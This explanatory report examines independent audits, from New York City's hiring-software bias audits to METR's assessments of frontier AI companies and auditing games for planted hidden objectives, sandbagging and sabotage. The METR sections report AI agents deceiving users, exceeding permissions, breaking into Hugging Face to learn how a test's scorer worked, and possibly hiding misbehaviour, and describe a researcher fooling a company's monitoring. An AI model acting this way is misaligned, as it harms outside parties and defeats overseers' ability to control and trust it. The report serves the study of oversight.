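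The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such software, might not know about the law, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or sent the notice by email, as the law allows, where the students couldn't see it. Or it might have commissioned an audit and kept the result private, which is the only one of these possibilities that is clearly a deliberate breach. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

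The employers' replies suggest that the definition matters a great deal. Of the 26 that completed a survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer had stopped using the software for jobs in New York City but still used it elsewhere. The sample was largely companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

The published reports were also suspiciously favourable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, since a low ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency build a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fine. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

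### The auditors' experience

Those accounts come from a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), for which the researchers invited 42 people and interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but didn't think the law worked well. People who had followed the drafting blamed lobbying by software vendors and large employers for the narrow definition. The study is better evidence of which problems can arise than of how common they are, because some of the researchers had submitted comments on the draft rules and not every auditor with a published report agreed to an interview.

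Auditors often had trouble getting data. The law places its duties on employers, but the vendor usually built the software and may hold the records. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get them, and others ran into confidentiality agreements. The city had little choice but to place the duties on employers, because many vendors are based outside its jurisdiction.

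The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some only calculated the ratios, while others prepared clients for an audit, advised them on reducing bias or certified that someone else had done an audit properly. Two pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some employers had used another in-house department as the independent auditor, though the city's rule excludes anyone who works for the employer.

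The rules left auditors a lot of freedom in choosing data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city forbids. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female.

### What the published audits measured

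In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the nine low ratios that Wright and colleagues found, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low ratio is enough to include an audit in the 53%. The later study also covered many more audits.

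The more serious problem was missing information. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and sometimes these applicants outnumbered the rest. Suppose the earlier example had 20 more applicants, all women who didn't state their sex. If the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 18/120, or 0.15, and the ratio would be 0.5. If it selected them all, the rate would be 38/120 and the ratio would be about 1.06. The published figure of 0.6 could therefore be consistent with a larger gap or with no disadvantage for women.

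Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

About one audit report in six used "test data" instead of records of real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the scores with a random number function, so the results had nothing to do with the software. Employers could also pool their data with other companies that used the same product, so a reader often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. And 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when every group is compared with the group that has the highest selection rate.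 Auditors had interpreted the formula in different ways.

### The city's enforcement

Enforcement relies mainly on complaints. The city asks people who complain for the name and type of the software, but an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know either. When Gerchick and colleagues published their 2025 study, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he found it "ineffective", partly because the city mishandled complaints and made mistakes when checking whether employers complied. According to a technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, the city had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the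 Comptroller's staff found at least 17. The post adds that the city had received only two complaints, and that when the reviewers made 12 test calls to its helpline, staff directed three of them correctly.

Employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which makes violations hard to detect. But the Comptroller's staff found many more problems than the city had when they reviewed the same 32 companies, so the city was responsible for at least some of the weak enforcement.

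The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had more money and staff, and advised companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described a broader city strategy on AI and work. More staff would help the city find employers that ignore the law but wouldn't widen the definition.

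### Poor measurement or poor design

Some of these failures do come from a limited understanding of how to measure bias. The city set no requirements for test data, explaining that it wanted to allow for "development of best practices in this rapidly developing field". It also didn't define a statistically significant audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules left auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Experts still disagree about whether the four-fifths rule is a good test of algorithms, and nobody can calculate an exact ratio when half the applicants haven't stated their race.

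But several of the measurement faults had simple remedies in 2023 that needed no new research. The city could have required auditors to use the cut-off score that the employer applies, to report how the software treated applicants of unknown race or sex, and to stop using invented scores.

The law's scope, the discretion it gave employers and its enforcement explain more of the failure, because they determined whether an audit took place and whether anyone saw it. A perfect measure of bias would have made no difference to the 23 employers that considered themselves exempt. If the law had covered any software that scores or ranks applicants, and the city had kept a public register of audits, even the crude impact ratio would have shown which products needed further investigation. Wright and colleagues recommend both changes.

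The lack of a pass mark was also a policy choice. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but federal agencies already treated figures below 0.8 as a warning sign, and the city could have required employers to investigate or explain them. Illinois took a more direct approach. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in a discriminatory way (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

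The case therefore gives only limited support to the argument that understanding must come before regulation. Waiting for better statistics wouldn't have widened the definition or made the city check employers properly. Gerchick and colleagues could identify many of the measurement faults only because the law had produced audits to examine. One auditor compared the law to a first pancake, which is usually bad but has to be made before the better ones.

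A bad audit can still mislead people in the meantime. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor passed software when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

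## METR: examining AI companies by their permission

New York's law on hiring software was weak, but it obliged some employers to find an auditor. No comparable law has supported the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies only when they agree. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to its *Updates*. It specialises in testing how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, including dangerous ones such as cyberattacks.

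Two of METR's engagements in 2026 show how much an outsider can learn with a company's permission and what it has to concede in return. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed four companies at once as a pilot for regular checks. In August it published an investigation of OpenAI after the breach of Hugging Face.

### Who pays METR

METR takes no payment from developers for its independent assessments. It also can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Other donors support it, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. No developer can therefore shut METR down by cancelling a contract.

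But donors can have their own views. Curi reports that critics have attacked some third-party evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. The critics presumably suspect that people who already think AI is very dangerous will pay for research that supports their view. METR's 2026 findings don't fit this suspicion especially well, since several of them found limits to the danger.

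METR also depends on developers for access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, which its donors can't buy. A company that dislikes a METR report can refuse the next request for access, though it can't cut off METR's income.

### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR investigated whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed each company as a whole because a developer's staff may work with a powerful model long before customers do. Most earlier assessments had examined one model at its public release.

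The companies first gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report after the companies had made these decisions.

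METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its donors, describes the evidence METR sorted into means, motive and opportunity. To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. The agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

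The evidence on motive came largely from real misbehaviour. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies had reported some of the incidents to METR privately. The agents often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete a hard task. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios.

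To assess opportunity, METR could draw on an experiment in which one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. This is a fairer comparison with an AI agent, because a company can monitor an agent's written reasoning.

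METR concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It told its donors that it could state this limit without the caveats earlier projects had needed because of the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access. METR would naturally stress the value of its work in a progress report to donors, but nobody could have reached the same conclusion from released products alone.

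### What the companies could withhold

None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made small corrections and additions in response. This was an improvement on previous arrangements, under which METR had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. But METR warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

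Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information. Approval came after the private report, so a company could read METR's conclusions about it and then leave. A reader therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. If companies with worse results are more likely to withdraw, the published assessments will make the industry look safer than it is. New York's employers created much the same problem when they paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

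Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. In response, METR put a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the Frontier Risk Report, where it said that, apart from cases noted in the text, the missing material was not important to the conclusions. This is useful, but it relies on METR's judgement of what was important. METR acknowledged that companies had removed several interesting details supporting its main claims and that it had not marked every removal.

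METR openly acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced its decision to offer the silent exit. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

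METR showed ordinary caution in leaving out a claim it couldn't properly defend. The lack of comparisons between companies is a greater loss, because a regulator with a small staff would want to know which company to inspect first. But four competitors might not have joined an exercise that would rank them. METR stands by its conclusions despite the compromises. One reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Advocacy groups drew a similar lesson, and Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argued that the findings showed why Congress should make third-party evaluation mandatory.

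### Six days at OpenAI

During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible until about a week later.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine the agents' behaviour. They agreed terms on 29 July. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. OpenAI released its own report the same day. The investigators had not seen it in advance, and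 checking its claims was not part of their job.

The agreement limited them to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed. Six resembled questions METR had recently proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the one about the test. The answer to that question might shift some of the blame to the people who wrote the test, but the question was sensible because some of the tasks turned out to be impossible to solve as intended.

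OpenAI also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from its last week. Related misbehaviour had begun during training in May, and the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

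OpenAI had a reason for the end date, since the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts both support this. The end date is reasonable for a history of one attack, but it doesn't explain why the investigators couldn't ask about causes and safeguards, which matter most for preventing the next one.

### The evidence and the AI analysts

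The evidence improved between visits. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in. A company that selects the evidence can give a misleading picture without meaning to. In their drafts, the investigators described gaps in the evidence, and OpenAI responded with a broader set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main communication channel. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

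They also tested whether the collection was complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, although many individual transcripts had small gaps. This put them in a much better position than New York's auditors, who often had to accept whatever a software vendor gave them.

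The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers but couldn't run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't repeat the test under slightly different conditions to see what would have changed the agents' behaviour.

Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so the three investigators couldn't read them all in six days. They delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI provided the computing for free and raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. METR took no payment, but estimated that it had used about $400,000 in free credits. The credits were a weak form of influence, because they were useful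 only for this work and were worth little compared with the $71 million METR had recently raised. But OpenAI could have slowed the investigation considerably by refusing to provide them.

A more serious problem was the quality of the analysis. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow, and the investigators could check only some of them. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one described an agent's plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious.

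GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents involved. METR found no specific instance of the analysts lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed. It judged that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But METR had six days, and would have had to leave most of the evidence unread if it hadn't used unreliable analysts.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report. To protect its intellectual property, it also limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the models' raw reasoning. The investigators' private report contained more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. After OpenAI commented on a draft, they changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. According to the redaction summary, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to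 the conclusions.

### The two engagements compared

| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the examiner? | METR designed the exercise; four companies agreed to join and could leave silently | OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research |
| Who paid? | METR, which takes no payment from developers for such work | METR, with about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI |
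| What could the examiner see? | The most capable internal models with their raw reasoning, and confidential information on capabilities, use and monitoring | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages and nine researchers, but not the main model; OpenAI set the dates, and the seven questions needed its agreement |
| Who controlled publication? | METR, but companies could redact or anonymise their own confidential information | METR, but OpenAI could redact non-public information and limited quotations of raw reasoning to thirty |

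Some readers of the Hugging Face report argued that no investigation on such terms could count as independent. OpenAI had decided what the investigators could study, could remove confidential passages and didn't have to invite anyone after the next incident. It would also get good publicity for submitting to an independent investigation. These critics generally praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms.

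In September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal took up the complaint in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He asked whether the company had denied the investigators any information and why it had provided data for such a short period. He also cited other researchers, who had later found nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on an abandoned German website. Those researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the activity by June. If they are right, the agreed dates kept a significant part of what happened from the people best placed to investigate it.

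METR responded to such concerns in the report. It thought that involving independent researchers early, while a company is still working out what happened, was very valuable, and it pointed to the more than one thousand unredacted transcripts and OpenAI's readiness to supply more. It called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for investigating misaligned behaviour. It also admitted that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

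The investigators' answers to the seven questions deserve considerable trust, because they had nearly complete records and could check them. News reports had said that the agents' motive was to steal the test's answers, but the investigators found that it was mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. But the critics are right about everything outside those questions. A redaction summary can show readers that evidence is missing, but it can't make up for questions that nobody was allowed to investigate. A precedent can also work against METR, since the next company may offer the same restrictions and call them normal.

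### More access, less evidence in print

METR's later work for Anthropic shows that better terms in one respect can come with worse results in another. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of a risk report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but it did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions.

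Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

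The new terms did allow METR to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

Readers can see that METR and Anthropic disagree but can't examine most of the evidence that would help them decide who is right. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached different conclusions from it.

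Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had anticipated this problem in September. Writing in a personal capacity, she argued that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science on losing control of AI could support either. An auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted way to test it. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about this risk, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Cotra wanted the evidence itself to be public, because a field can't develop standards from judgements that nobody else can inspect. Her argument counts against a law requiring auditors to certify that a model is safe, but it supports disclosure rules like those Casper and colleagues proposed.

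Companies have legitimate secrets, and an examiner that holds them becomes a target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Working on a developer's premises reduces this danger, but it lets the developer control what the examiner can take away and show to others.

### Investigating incidents without an invitation

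On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a plan for investigations that would go much further. It wants companies to keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and to investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, investigators would first establish the scope of the misbehaviour, including how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, such as particular training runs that rewarded the behaviour. The developer's planned remedy might not remove that cause.

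Such an investigation would require running every model involved and reproducing its behaviour, reading full transcripts, interviewing staff and running automated searches of the training data. Investigators could also remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. METR thinks all this could take weeks or months, with a narrower early inquiry to establish basic facts. Its six days at OpenAI were close to that early inquiry. The investigators had transcripts and interviews but no working copy of the main model, and root causes were out of scope.

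Investigators also need developers to preserve evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 proposal from the research organisation GovAI, sorts the causes of incidents into three groups: the system itself (such as dangerous training data), its surroundings (such as malicious instructions planted by an attacker), and the agent's reasoning (such as a misunderstood request). To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documents about the system, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. The proposal recommends that developers keep this material and give it to them on request. METR has since urged companies to give recording and monitoring tools the same protection as critical security systems, because AI agents may try to hide their misbehaviour.

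Several people have proposed making all of this compulsory. Common Dreams reported in September that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI had called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies. Critics of the August terms have suggested the National Transportation Safety Board as a model. This independent American agency investigates aircraft crashes and other serious transport accidents. It is publicly funded, can subpoena evidence and publishes its own findings, but it cannot regulate or fine airlines.

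A similar body for AI would change most of the answers in the table. The developer wouldn't choose the investigator, pay it or set its questions, and the investigator wouldn't need to please the company to get access to the next incident. Aviation also offers a partial answer to the shortage of experts, because the safety board lets manufacturers and airlines help gather technical facts but excludes them from the final analysis. Courts can't use the board's own report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes cooperation less risky for a company. A similar rule might ease METR's worry about discouraging companies from being open.

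The comparison is weaker for detecting incidents. A plane crash is hard to hide, whereas an AI agent can misbehave inside a company without any sign visible to outsiders. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, companies that agents had breached and government evaluators. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, but EU rules don't require an independent external investigation. Without a broader reporting duty than California's, which didn't cover the attack, an American investigator would still depend on companies to report incidents voluntarily.

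## How access affects what outsiders find

METR's investigators couldn't run the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody can say how much this affected what they found. Almost every real examination has this problem, because there is no list of the model's actual faults to compare with the examiner's findings. Researchers can get around it with an auditing game, in which one group gives a model a fault and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. By giving some examiners more access than others, researchers can also get an idea of how much access matters.

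### A model with a planted objective

The best-known auditing game appeared in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic's Samuel Marks and colleagues. The objective they planted exploits a weakness in chatbot training. A second program, called a reward model, scores the chatbot's answers, and training pushes the chatbot towards high scores. The reward model should give higher scores to the answers people would prefer, but it makes mistakes.

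According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, Anthropic researchers invented 52 mistakes of this kind, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and taught a version of Claude about them. They trained it to seek high scores instead of doing what users wanted, so it might add chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Then they trained it to hide this objective when asked about it directly. The project took several months.

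Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data. The fourth had only black-box access, through a programming interface. The first three found the objective, and the fourth failed despite extensive efforts.

VentureBeat describes two of the techniques that worked on this model. A chatbot learns from conversations in which a user and an assistant take turns, so it can write either side. The researchers had trained the model to hide its objective when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as the user. When they made it write the user's next message, it sometimes revealed the objective. They also used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's activations down into features a person can interpret. Some of these features became active when the model was processing its objective, even if the question was innocuous.

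In a later version of the game, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found that winning depended on interpretability tools and on searching the training data by meaning. The fourth team had neither, so it had to work from the model's replies, which the researchers had trained the model to keep free of clues.

### How much four teams can prove

The result is striking, but it comes from only four teams. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the one team to fail would be the team with the least access. The teams may also have differed in skill. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, its failure doesn't show which mattered more.

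The teams examined only one model, and its fault was artificial. Researchers plant such faults with a short burst of narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results from these games can vary greatly with how the researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviour will help with natural behaviour.

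Anthropic was also an unusually helpful developer. It wanted the teams to have a fair chance, so it gave three of them training data that could lead to the answer. A company with something to hide could supply a less useful sample, and even a well-meaning one can choose badly, as OpenAI did when it first selected transcripts for METR. Marks told VentureBeat that it was a little too early to require such audits, but that the industry should consider making them best practice within the year.

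### Repeating the game with AI auditors

People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first round. In July 2025 Anthropic therefore gave its original game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate their ability.

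A much larger test, *AuditBench*, followed in February 2026. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising everything that Anthropic's researchers do. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time, and succeeded if any of them was right.

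The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best three tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without using the target model's internals. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, for example to make the target continue raw text or begin its answer with words the investigator had chosen. The same techniques without the second model were no better than chat. Tools that used the target's internals did worse than the best three, and one of them, which was meant to make the model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%. It made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on those.

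The AuditBench results complicate the lesson of the 2025 game. The tools that read the internals often produced a relevant clue, but the investigator didn't know how to use it. One tool pointed to programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a human expert might have done better. It also had no training data to search, so AuditBench didn't test one advantage the three successful teams had.

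Black-box access also varies. Some forms let an examiner choose the first words of the model's reply, or make the model write the user's message. These techniques don't require access to the weights, but public chat products don't normally offer them. An examiner with this kind of access may therefore find things that a member of the public can't.

On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows whether a future model with a fault that arose naturally would be more like these models or the ones that were easy to audit.

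Human examiners with deep access can fail too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that Britain's AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. Two of five models hid some of their abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. One team, which had 160 working hours and access to the models' outputs and activations, classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

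Permission to train the models was still valuable. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both concealing models. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team couldn't treat every improvement as proof of concealment. An examiner who only wants to know a model's best performance may not need to know whether the model was concealing it.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. They didn't train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which made the auditing task easier. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then classified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's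 summaries and scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts and was lost when the software averaged and summarised them, so an outsider who received only the summary would have missed both.

More material doesn't always make a measurement more accurate, however. In *Audit tools of the trade* (October 2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues gave an AI auditor different background documents and had it test how often other models cheated on impossible coding tasks. A panel of AI judges scored the cheating from 1 to 10. When the auditor could browse a real software project, one average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When it had records of the model's earlier behaviour on a similar test, another rose from 1.7 to 6.1. A short description of that test, without the records, produced most of the same increase. Two outsiders could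 therefore examine the same model and publish very different scores because they started with different documents. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, whatever access the examiner has.

### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) made the general case for deeper access a year before Anthropic's game. The three people who wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also co-wrote this paper. It argued that an examiner who can only ask a model questions can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but can't rule one out. It also introduced the term "outside-the-box access" for material about how a company built and uses its model, such as training data, documents and the results of internal tests.

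A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the first point. Suppose an examiner sends the imaginary model Heron 3,000 requests, drawn at random from real use, and gets no dangerous answer. If one request in 1,000 led to a dangerous answer, the chance of seeing none would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

She can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. If Heron handles a million requests a day, it could still give almost 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also applies only to requests like the ones she sampled, so it can't rule out a rare phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour.

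| Access | What the examiner can do | What she can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send requests and count failures | That a failure exists, or is rare among similar requests | Whether other requests would cause one |
| The model's reasoning | Read the steps it writes before answering | Whether a poor answer looks like inability or a refusal | Whether those steps really led to the answer |
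| Weights and activations | Search for weaknesses mathematically, retrain the model, study its internal state | What the model can do at its best, with stronger evidence that a behaviour is absent | How the behaviour arose |
| Training data | Search for harmful or revealing material | Where a behaviour probably came from | Whether the model learned everything in the data |
| Documents | Compare internal tests and logs with public claims | Whether the company did what it said | Whether the documents are complete |
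| Staff | Ask what the documents mean and why people made certain decisions | Which evidence is missing or misleading | Whether the answers are candid |

Casper and colleagues give an example of what internal access adds. Suppose an examiner worries that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. With only its outputs, she can compare its answers to many questions, but she may miss the questions that would reveal the problem. With access to its activations, she can train a program to detect the user's politics from them. If the program can't, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, even on questions she never asked.

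Access to training data can help outsiders find the source of a problem. Researchers who searched widely used public datasets found hateful and sexual material, including images of child abuse, that the datasets' users had overlooked. Someone who examined only the finished model might have noticed a bad answer but would have struggled to trace it to the data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box testing should be the minimum in any audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system. A document may describe an earlier version, or a safeguard that the company later switched off, so an examiner with excellent documents should still test the product.

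What evaluators find also depends on how much time they have. The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of two Claude models had about a week. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Full access to the weights would be of limited use to evaluators with so little time.

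Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels that combine access to the model with information about it. The lowest is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update. The highest is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a model that is far more capable than its predecessors or a release that depends on the evaluation. Naming the level in a report would help readers judge it, since "an outside firm tested the model" can describe either extreme. But having standard levels wouldn't require a developer to offer the higher ones.

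### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access, most obviously the risk that someone will steal the weights. Charnock and colleagues add that even the probabilities a model assigns to each word can reveal details of its design. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and even an honest evaluator who works for several companies might carry know-how between them. Deeper access also takes up more of the developer's staff time.

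Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. An examiner could run her tests on the full model through the developer's servers and receive the results without copying the weights. She could first practise on a mock version. For work that requires more freedom, she could visit a secure room at the company, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. Contracts could forbid her to disclose secrets, and the law could bar conflicts of interest, as it does for American financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than outside examiners, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

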